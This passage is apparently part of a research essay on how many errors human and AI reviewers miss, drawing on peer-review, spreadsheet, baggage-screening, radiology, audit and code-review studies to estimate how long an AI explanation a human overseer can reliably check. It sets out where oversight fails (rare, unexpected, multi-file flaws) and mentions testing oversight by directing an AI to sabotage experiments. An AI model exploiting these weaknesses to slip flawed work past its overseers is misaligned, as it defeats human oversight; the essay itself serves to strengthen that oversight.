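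Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, the 221 reviewers who replied commented on a median of two, and nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. Results were similar in a group that did not know it was in a study, so the low scores probably don't come from people making less effort in an artificial test.

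The largest trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training helps reviewers. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers received three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, some attended a one-day workshop, some received a package to study at home, and the rest had no training.

| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
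|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find at most one more error out of nine. By the third paper the difference was no longer significant. The trained reviewers hadn't got worse, but the untrained ones had partly caught up, perhaps because the third paper was easier or weaker reviewers had dropped out. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

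Most reviewers correctly recommended rejection. Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. This can't fully explain the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that over 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of the others.

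The verdicts also make reviewers look more reliable than they would be on a nearly sound paper. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of noticing each serious error will notice at least one about 96% of the time if the paper has nine, but only 30% of the time if it has one. An overseer is more likely to face an explanation with one serious error, since an explanation with nine probably won't reach a human reviewer.

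### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is easier to check than a medical trial because most cells have a single right answer. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, 60 undergraduates inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

Three people who each find a random 63% of the errors should together find about 95%. The groups fell well short of that, which suggests that some errors are hard for nearly everyone, so adding reviewers gives less protection than simple arithmetic implies. (Groups may also have talked themselves out of some correct findings.)

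Panko has generally found that people catch typing mistakes more easily than faulty reasoning, and that omissions are especially hard to catch. If a budget leaves out insurance, every formula in it may still be correct. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know what should be there, which depends more on background knowledge than on careful reading. Schroter and colleagues found something similar at the *BMJ*, where reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

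Students aren't expert auditors, and seeded errors may differ from natural ones. Panko and Salvatore Aurigemma addressed the second problem in 2010 by using spreadsheets with natural errors. Detection rates were similar to those for seeded errors. Two commercial error-checking programs flagged almost none of these natural errors.

### Rare flaws

The material in all these studies contained many errors. Most work that reaches a real overseer is probably sound, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

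People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a task resembling airport baggage screening, in which people looked for tools among other overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers are also affected. In a 2013 study, radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a set of mammograms where half the cases had cancer, but 30% when the researchers added the same cases to the ordinary workload.

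Searchers seem to adjust to how often they expect to find a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as targets become rarer, searchers grow less willing to report one, decide sooner that there is nothing to find, and look at fewer objects before giving up. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the effect is that they want more evidence before reporting a target. Looking at fewer objects is worse, because they can't report a target they never looked at.

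The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

Searching a picture for a few seconds is very different from reading an argument for an hour, so the size of the effect may differ, but there is some evidence that the direction is the same. In a 2018 study by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, people sorting emails caught a smaller share of attacks when attacks made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 20%.

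Suppose that 100 of 10,000 explanations are false. At Wolfe's two miss rates, a reviewer would approve either 7 or 30 of the false ones. An experiment in which half the items are wrong, like the one with DeepSeek's exam answers, may therefore overestimate how well people would do at work. A reviewer who approved all 10,000 explanations would be right 99% of the time and might mistake that record for evidence of skill.

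### Unexpected flaws

People who are looking for one kind of problem can miss another that is clearly visible. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for small lumps in CT scans of the lungs. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average lump. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

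A 2021 experiment by Lauren Williams and colleagues tested whether radiologists notice real abnormalities they aren't looking for. When radiologists were looking for lung lumps, 66% missed a large breast mass in the same scan. In a follow-up, other radiologists looked for a wider range of problems, and only 3% missed the mass. These radiologists evidently had the skill to see it, and most of the difference came from the instructions.

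Finding one problem can also distract an auditor from others. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites evidence that radiologists who notice one abnormality become less likely to notice others.

An overseer with a checklist is in much the same position as the radiologists looking for lumps. Suppose a reviewer's checklist for an explanation of a model's refusal covers whether the chemistry is right and whether the steps follow. The reviewer could complete it without noticing that the researchers tested the explanation on a different version of the model. Broader instructions might help, but they take longer to follow, and someone still has to think of the unexpected problem. When nearly every explanation is sound, reviewers get little practice at recognising unfamiliar failures.

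### Deficient audits and missed misstatements

Unlike most expert reviews, financial audits are themselves checked by a regulator. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a selection of audits each year. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

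The 39% is the share of inspected audits that were deficient, not the share of accounts that were wrong. An auditor who accepts a company's own list of its stock without counting any of it has done a deficient audit, even if the list is accurate. Another auditor may count a proper sample and miss a fraud in a warehouse outside the sample. The inspectors also choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower.

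The number of missed misstatements is much harder to know, because many never come to light. But the deficiency rate may be more relevant to overseers, because a deficient audit doesn't count as verification even when the accounts turn out to be right. Inspectors could review approvals of AI explanations in the same way, by checking what evidence the reviewer gathered before approving. This would measure how many approvals had enough evidence, but not how many were mistaken.

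### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in a bay on the right side.

Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod's safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to find the danger, but called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

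The fire depended on a combination of design features. The duct dated from the original aircraft. A cooling system added later kept it hot during flight, and mid-air refuelling equipment, added after that, created a new way for fuel to escape. A reviewer who considered each change separately could have found all of them acceptable.

But the safety case had an entry for fire in that part of the aircraft, so nobody needed to discover the combination from scratch. It rated a fuel leak there as improbable, meaning it might happen once or twice in the life of the whole fleet. The RAF's inquiry later found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year. Anyone who compared the rating with the maintenance records would have had reason to question it.

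BAE Systems presented the task as complete without disclosing that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, endorsed the work without having read the reports, and the ministry's team accepted it.

Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases in general for their length and dense style, and recommended much shorter documents that concentrate on the main risks. Length seems to have mattered here, because it led busy people to rely on a presentation and made unfinished entries easy to overlook. But it can't be the main explanation, because anyone could have counted the open hazards in about an hour and seen that the work wasn't finished.

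A bigger problem was that almost everyone assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. As in the rare-target effect, people who expect to find nothing stop looking early. A shorter document would have been easier to check, but only for someone who thought there might be a problem to find. Safety cases for AI systems carry the same risk.

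### People and AI checking research papers

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial that compared how well teams with different levels of AI use checked published social science. The trial randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results and look for coding errors. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper or the code themselves.

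| | People only | People with AI | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-led results are weak evidence about current systems, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. More worryingly, people with AI found fewer than half as many major errors as people without it. They may have trusted ChatGPT too much or spent their time on the small problems it raised. A better model wouldn't necessarily prevent either, though it might find the major errors itself.

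More recent AI systems compare much better with people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and backed by evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant.

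The comparison somewhat favors AI because the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who lists only the five best points will usually score higher per point. The study gives no detection rates because nobody knew how many flaws the papers contained. Two human reviewers overlapped on only 3% of their criticisms, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers, so a second person adds more variety than a second AI system does.

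Recent studies have measured how often AI reviewers catch planted errors, but the main ones had no human reviewers for comparison. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught about 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers.

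*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on policy research and found that the best detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% comes from a test with one error at a time, and other mixtures of errors may be harder to detect.

These rates are far above the roughly one-third of errors that medical reviewers found, but the papers and errors were different. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a November 2026 news report, describes a more direct comparison in which GPT and Claude caught many more errors in medical studies than human reviewers did. On present evidence, the best AI systems probably find more planted errors than a typical journal reviewer, who in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on each paper.

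However, someone has to decide which of the AI's criticisms are right. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure false alarms.

### Where expert checking works well

Breast screening is an example of expert checking that works. Constance Lehman and colleagues reported in 2017 on about 1.7 million digital mammograms from the United States. Radiologists detected 87% of the cancers that came to light within a year, even though only about six women in every thousand had one. This detection rate was higher than in the 2013 experiment with rare cancers, which used a selected set of cases. It may be a slight overestimate, because slow-growing cancers can take more than a year to appear.

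Several conditions probably help radiologists. Mammograms show the same standard views of each breast, and radiologists can compare them with the patient's earlier images. They report their findings in standard categories. American clinics must follow up on suspicious results, so radiologists can learn which of their warnings were right. Nobody has tested how much each of these conditions contributes, and radiologists' years of training on this kind of image may also help.

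The high detection rate comes with many false alarms. Radiologists gave about 11% of healthy women a false alarm, so for every thousand women they found about five cancers and raised about 110 false alarms. This is acceptable because a second test can usually settle whether a woman has cancer. An overseer who questioned 11% of sound explanations would also need a second test, and there often isn't an easy one for explanations of a model's internal workings.

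Feedback has to show people what they missed. In trials at another medical journal, reviewers received the editor's rating of their report. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined these trials with others on training and mentoring and found no effect on the quality of reviews, although the estimate was imprecise. A rating shows reviewers whether the editor liked their report, but the editor may have missed the same errors. In the baggage experiments, people received the correct answer each time during the bursts of common targets, which may be why the bursts worked.

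Standard formats help most when they make a check easy to carry out. Reminders alone seem to do little, as Cochrane found that emailing reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were. The social scientists in Brodeur and colleagues' trial received the data, the code and a picture of the table to reproduce, so they could see at once whether their numbers matched. Nearly all the teams working without AI reproduced the numbers. But if the original code merges two datasets incorrectly, running it will still produce the published numbers, so a team can pass this check without noticing the error.

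## How large an explanation can a person check reliably?

None of the studies so far was designed to find the largest explanation a person can verify, but combining their results gives a rough estimate. One careful reviewer can probably check a few dozen ordinary steps reliably, as long as no step requires relating more than four things at once.

### The measured limits

| Kind of complexity | What researchers measured | How firm it is |
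|---|---|---|
| Interacting parts | Experienced people struggled with four interacting variables and did no better than chance with five (*How many variables can humans process?*) | Fairly firm for unfamiliar problems, but based on 30 people |
| Interacting parts in motion | People imagined about one moving object at a time (*The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*) | Firm for bouncing balls, unknown for software |
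| Length | 61% of reviewers found a bug in the first of five files and 36% found it in the last (Fregnan and colleagues) | Moderate, since the effect was unclear for a second bug |
| Length, running a model by hand | People failed on models of more than about 100 operations (Slack and colleagues) | Weak, since all the large models were neural networks |
| Pace | Developers caught more than half of their own defects at 200 lines an hour or less | Moderate, since they chose their own pace |
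| New concepts | Each one added about six seconds to a question, with no clear loss of accuracy | Weak, since nobody had to look for errors |
| Detection rate | About a third of serious errors in medical papers, half of simple bugs in code, 87% of breast cancers | Fairly firm within each field, but hard to compare between fields |

Radiologists get credit for flagging the right mammogram, but medical reviewers have to describe the error, so the last row doesn't show that radiologists are better at checking.

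This difference in scoring can matter a lot. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight AI models 265 real code changes to software such as Firefox, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw, and on average the models found 63%. In about two thirds of the misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but misidentified the cause. Counting those reports as detections would raise the average to 88%.

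Studies also differ in which flaws they count. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM system in which inspections found 82% of the known defects. The inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines, and unit tests found another 8. If the code had contained 20 more per thousand lines that nobody found, the true detection rate would have been 58%.

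The calculations below assume that a person checking an explanation finds 60% of the errors, close to the 63% that students found in the spreadsheet experiment in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999). The 60% rate is slightly high for code, since Panko cites earlier experiments in which people inspecting programs caught about half of the errors.

### How missed flaws add up

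Suppose an explanation has n steps, each step has a probability p of containing a flaw, and the reviewer finds a share d of the flaws. A flaw slips through at any given step with probability p(1 − d). If the steps are independent, the chance that no flaw slips through the whole explanation is

(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If an explanation has 200 steps, each step has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and a reviewer detects 60% of flaws, then on average the explanation contains two flaws, of which the reviewer finds 1.2 and misses 0.8. Each step has a 0.4% chance of containing a flaw that the reviewer misses, so the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%.

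The table shows roughly how many steps an explanation can contain if the reviewer is to have a 90% chance of missing nothing.

| Steps that contain a flaw | Reviewer finds 30% | Reviewer finds 60% | Reviewer finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5 | 9 | 35 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 26 | 105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 150 | 260 | 1,050 |

One flaw in a hundred lines is an optimistic estimate for code that people have just written. In records of about 10,000 industrial code inspections, programmers made errors in roughly 2 to 4% of statements. The trade site CM Crossroads gives a rule of thumb of at least 50 defects per thousand lines of new code, and perhaps 20 to 30 for mature code. In the Lucent inspections, Porter and colleagues recorded a median of 12 true defects per thousand lines, and the reviewers must have missed some. The rate is probably much lower in a proof that a mathematician has polished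 for a year. It might also be much lower in code that an AI system has tested before submitting, but that will vary with the system and the task.

The definition of a step has little effect on the answer, because cutting every step in half doubles n but roughly halves p. The answer depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of flaws before review. With a detection rate of 60%, the reviewer has a 90% chance of missing no flaws only if that number is about 0.26 or lower. At 0.26, about 77% of explanations have no flaws even before review.

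So reviewing an explanation makes less difference than people might expect. If a reviewer catches 60% of flaws, the explanation can be two and a half times as long as an unreviewed one for the same confidence that no flaw remains. If the reviewer catches 90%, it can be ten times as long.

The formula also underestimates the chance of missing a flaw in a long explanation, because it assumes the reviewer is as alert at the last step as at the first. If the detection rate fell steadily from 60% to 36% over the 200 steps, much as it did for the discount bug in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the chance of missing at least one flaw would rise from 55% to about 65%.

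### Adding reviewers

Suppose 1,000 explanations reach a reviewer and 100 of them have a single fatal flaw. The reviewer finds 60 of the flaws and approves the other 40 flawed explanations along with the 900 sound ones. An approved explanation then has a 4.3% chance of being flawed (40 in 940), down from 10%. A second reviewer who also finds 60% of flaws, and misses them independently of the first, would catch another 24. That leaves 16 flawed explanations among the 916 approved, or 1.7%.

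This improvement stops if some flaws are invisible to everyone. The right-hand column below shows the case where a fifth of the flaws are invisible to every reviewer. Each reviewer still finds 60% of all flaws, which is 75% of the visible ones.

| Reviewers who approve | Chance of a fatal flaw if misses are independent | Chance if a fifth of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
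| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

With invisible flaws, the chance never falls below about 2.2%, no matter how many people approve. The first reviewer's result is the same in both columns, so nobody could tell which column applies from one reviewer's detection rate.

Both columns assume that reviewers never reject a sound explanation. People who judged DeepSeek's exam answers with a one-sided explanation rejected a quarter of the correct answers. If a reviewer rejected sound explanations at the same rate, the chance that an approved explanation has a fatal flaw would rise from 4.3% to 5.6%, because fewer sound explanations would be approved. Requiring approval from two such reviewers would block 44% of the sound explanations.

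AI reviewers face a similar trade-off. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), using three AI reviewers instead of one caught more of the key bugs but produced more false alarms. The system needed a further step to filter the comments.

### Do reviewers miss the same flaws?

The assumption that a fifth of flaws are invisible is illustrative, but it is close to what Panko's spreadsheet experiment implies. If invisible errors were the only reason that groups of three found 83% of the errors rather than 95%, about 16% of all errors would be invisible. The true share could be lower, since discussion within the groups may explain part of the gap.

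The evidence for AI reviewers is clearer. In Yang and colleagues' test of eight models, the best found 78% of the 265 flaws and the worst found 33%. If the models' misses had been independent, there would have been about a 5% chance of even one flaw escaping all eight, but 23 did. Three of the leading models found 238 flaws between them, and the other five added only four.

The models may have missed the same flaws because they share training data, because the flaws are hard to find, or because the grading was too strict on those cases. A more thorough review procedure using one of the same models found six of the 22 flaws it was tried on, so at least some were detectable. However, each of the six successful reports listed between 14 and 32 findings, so a person would still have had to work out which one mattered.

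Engineers faced this problem decades ago with safety-critical software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system acts on the majority's output. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined 27 versions written separately at two universities. Each was very reliable, but several versions failed together on substantially more inputs than would be expected if their failures were independent.

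Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that nobody can assume separately written versions of a program fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. AI has now made extra versions easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. These versions can still share mistakes, especially if one model writes them all.

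In the Lucent inspections, Porter and colleagues found that teams of four reviewers did no better than teams of two, even though reviewers' lists of defects rarely overlapped and a third or fourth reader should have added something new. One reason may be that the larger teams dismissed more of their members' findings at the meeting, some of which may have been real defects. Overseers could avoid this by submitting their objections separately and requiring an answer to each one.

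*Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) put the most efficient inspection team size at two to four and found little gain beyond seven. This is weaker evidence than the Lucent experiment because a simulation's results depend on what its designers assume about overlap.

Choosing better reviewers may help more than adding more reviewers. According to *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a summary of this line of research, team organisation explained about 2% of the variation in defects found, while inputs such as the reviewers' expertise explained about 50%. In the example above, one reviewer who finds 90% of flaws would lower the chance of a fatal flaw to 1.1%, a lower chance than with two independent reviewers who each find 60%. Such a reviewer is hard to identify, however, because years of experience are a poor guide.

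### Which explanations can reviewers share out?

At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 33 hours to read a 10,000-line explanation. A thorough check would probably take longer. At the pace of the Lucent inspections, 10,000 lines would take 220 person-hours, including meetings and the author's time.

If each line can be judged separately, ten people can split the reading and finish in an afternoon. But if one line in 100 is flawed and they catch 60% of the flaws, about 40 of the roughly 100 flaws in a 10,000-line explanation will remain. For the reviewers to have a 90% chance of missing none, the original flaw rate would have to be no more than one in 38,000 lines.

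Dividing an explanation among several people also makes it easier to miss flaws in how the parts fit together. If ten people each read one section, they may approve all ten even though section 3 assumes something that section 8 contradicts. To catch this, someone has to compare the sections with each other, and ten sections form 45 pairs.

A single judgement with five interacting parts can't be divided among five people, because someone who studies only one variable can't tell what the combination does. Asking all five to study the whole problem doesn't help either if each is guessing. A reviewer who guesses approves half of the flawed explanations and half of the sound ones, so a 10% chance of a fatal flaw remains 10% after any number of approvals. The solution is to find a method that splits the problem without losing information, as the subtractions did for the cake table.

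Most real explanations fall between these extremes. Yang and colleagues counted how many files a reader needs to understand each flaw. The AI models found 70% of flaws that involved one file but only 39% of those that involved five or more. In the example with a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, a clean review would lower the chance to 3.3% if the reviewer catches flaws at the 70% rate, but only to 6.4% at the 39% rate.

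The difference persisted among changes of similar size, and the length of a change was only weakly related to how many models found its flaw. This suggests that interacting parts are a bigger obstacle than length, at least for these models. But the researchers didn't assign flaws to files at random, so flaws that span many files may be harder to find for other reasons too.

There is similar evidence for human reviewers. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) studied changes to Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system. Reviewers were less likely to identify a security defect when the change covered more directories.

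An explanation's structure can also make it safer. If two separate arguments support the same conclusion, a flaw in one doesn't ruin the other. Suppose each argument has 200 steps and a 55% chance of containing a missed flaw, and a single flaw makes it fail. The chance that both fail is about 30%, provided they don't share an assumption.

### Objections to the estimate

The formula works for both lines of code and steps of a proof because it depends on the number of expected flaws, but reading times for one don't apply to the other. The eight mathematicians in Weber's study each considered about 28 claims in roughly an hour. At that pace, 200 claims would take about seven hours, while 200 lines of code would take 40 minutes at 300 lines an hour.

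Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers tend to plant errors that are clearly wrong. Studies of natural errors leave out whatever nobody has found yet, so neither kind of study gives a reliable detection rate. The Chromium OS study compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so the 58% of reviews that caught a defect doesn't measure how often reviewers succeed.

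In spreadsheets, where researchers have tested both kinds of error, people detected them at similar rates. The bigger worry is that flaws are probably rarer at work than in most experiments, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Explanations written to convince could lower the detection rate further. If it fell from 60% to 40%, the limit of 26 steps in the earlier table would fall to 17.

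Many flaws don't affect the conclusion, and this objection changes the estimate most. For example, a proof with a wrong constant can still establish its theorem. If only one flaw in five is fatal, the chance of missing a fatal one in 200 steps falls from 55% to 15%, and the 26-step limit rises to about 130.

That calculation assumes reviewers find fatal flaws as often as harmless ones, which may not be true. The models in Yang and colleagues' test found 73% of memory-safety flaws but 52% of logic errors, so detection depends on the type of flaw. The overseer also has to recognise which flaws are harmless, and that can require understanding the whole argument.

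### The range that survives

If one step in a hundred is flawed, an overseer can check an explanation of up to about 17 to 130 steps with a 90% chance of missing no important flaw. The lower limit assumes that the overseer detects 40% of flaws and that every flaw matters. The upper limit assumes that the overseer detects 60% and that one flaw in five matters. If the author makes a tenth as many mistakes, both limits are about ten times higher, so an overseer who knows authors' error rates can accept much longer explanations from careful authors.

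The range applies only when reviewers already know the terms and can judge each step by considering four or fewer interacting parts. New concepts slowed readers down in the experiments, but nobody has measured how many an explanation can introduce before reviewers start to miss its flaws.

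## How can a team measure what its reviewers miss?

Published detection rates vary too widely for a team to assume that any one applies to its own reviewers. To measure its own rate, a team can plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch. It can also compare the flaws that different reviewers find to estimate how many they all missed. A newer proposal is to examine whether the people responsible for the work understand it, though nobody has shown that this reduces missed flaws.

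### Planting errors

To plant an error, someone who isn't reviewing the work adds one, records where it is and sends the work through ordinary review. Most items should have no planted error, so that reviewers don't come to expect one and the team can count false alarms. After the review, someone must remove every planted error, including the ones reviewers missed. For code, software can enforce this by blocking a change until the planted bug is gone. A reviewer who caught the planted error should look at the item again without it, since finding one problem can stop people from looking for others.

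The errors a team plants can largely determine what share its reviewers catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. People found and fixed 39% of these hidden defects overall, but 75% on the easiest task and 8% on the hardest. A team that planted only the easy kind would overestimate its reviewers. Asking people how confident they are is no substitute for planting errors, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect.

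A team can create realistic errors to plant by changing the details of mistakes that its own reviewers missed and that were found later. Accounts of a model's internal workings rarely have a record of such mistakes, but a team can still plant an error in one. In the bleach example, someone could swap the labels of two features, and a reviewer who compared the account with the raw data could catch the swap. This would test whether reviewers look at the data, but not whether they notice a wrong label that fits the data, because nobody can plant that error without knowing the right label.

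A company could test its whole oversight system in a similar way. According to Bodkin and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes directing an AI system to sabotage experiments and checking whether the company's oversight catches the sabotage.

### Planted threats at airports

Every day at many airports, software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport that planted threats in 2.9% of bags, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images.

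The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these in 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. Screeners who did well on planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. Planted-image scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes, but they overstate how many real threats the airport would catch.

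Planted threats are easier to spot partly because some look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on planted images from a large airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to notice. They calculated that removing these artifacts would raise the miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

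When researchers left out simple, uncluttered bags, baggage screeners' detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and a real smuggler would presumably choose a cluttered bag. Planting errors in short, tidy explanations could likewise make reviewers look better than they would be on long, tangled ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large collection of planted threats that represents what screeners need to find.

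A common objection to planting errors is that reviewers learn to expect or recognise them. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the detection rate for planted images rose over the four years. Screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They may have become more careful, but they had also learned that the experiment contained hidden defects.

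Airports plant threats partly to keep screeners alert, because real threats are rare. Planted errors could do the same for reviewers, but the effect may not last long. In the programming experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a sound task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but they suggest that an occasional planted error won't keep reviewers alert. A detection rate measured while a team is often planting errors may also overstate what reviewers catch once the planting stops.

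### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a team plants 30 errors and its reviewers catch them all. If the true miss rate is m and each error is an independent test, the chance of this result is

(1 − m)³⁰

Suppose a team plants 30 errors in the explanations it gives its reviewers, and they catch all 30. If their miss rate were 9.5%, the chance of this would be 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 9.5%, but it can't rule out a rate of 8%. If the reviewers miss one of the 30, this upper limit rises to about 15%. When they miss none, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors, so to show that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300 planted errors.

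Most reviewers will miss more than one planted error. If they catch 18 of 30, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. If an explanation has one flaw per hundred steps, reviewers at the low end of that interval could check about 18 steps with a 90% chance of missing no flaws, and reviewers at the high end could check about 46. These figures apply only to the kinds of error that the team planted.

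Collecting the data also takes time. A team that plants errors in 2.9% of items, as the airport did, needs about 1,030 items to plant 30 errors. One reviewer who handles 20 items a week would take about a year to review them. Ten reviewers could finish in about five weeks, but their combined rate might hide one person who misses nearly everything.

Scoring individual reviewers takes far more data than measuring a combined rate for the team. At the airport, each screener had to see an average of about 125 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Reaching 90% took 481 images. Few people review enough explanations for that, so most teams will have to use a combined rate.

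A team will probably have to repeat the measurement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, last year's detection rate may overstate how much this year's reviewers catch.

### Estimating what everyone missed

A team can also use the overlap between its reviewers' lists to estimate how many flaws remain, without planting any. This is capture-recapture, the fish-counting method that the Lucent researchers considered and abandoned.

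Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in an explanation, Ben finds 10 working separately, and 6 are the same. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all flaws. His 10 would then be half of the total, which gives an estimate of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. This estimate is rough because a small change in the overlap changes it a lot. If they had shared 5 flaws, the estimate would be 7, and if they had shared 7, it would be 2. Someone also has to discard the false alarms and decide when two reports describe the same flaw.

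The calculation assumes that the flaws Ana found are no easier for Ben to find than the rest. They probably are easier, since some flaws are easier for everyone. Suppose an explanation has 25 easy flaws and 25 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones. Each then finds 25 flaws, and on average they share 17 of them (16 easy and 1 hard). The estimate is 25 × 25 / 17, or about 37. They have found 33 between them, so the team would think it had missed about 4 flaws when it had actually missed 17. Adding flaws that no reviewer can see would not change the estimate.

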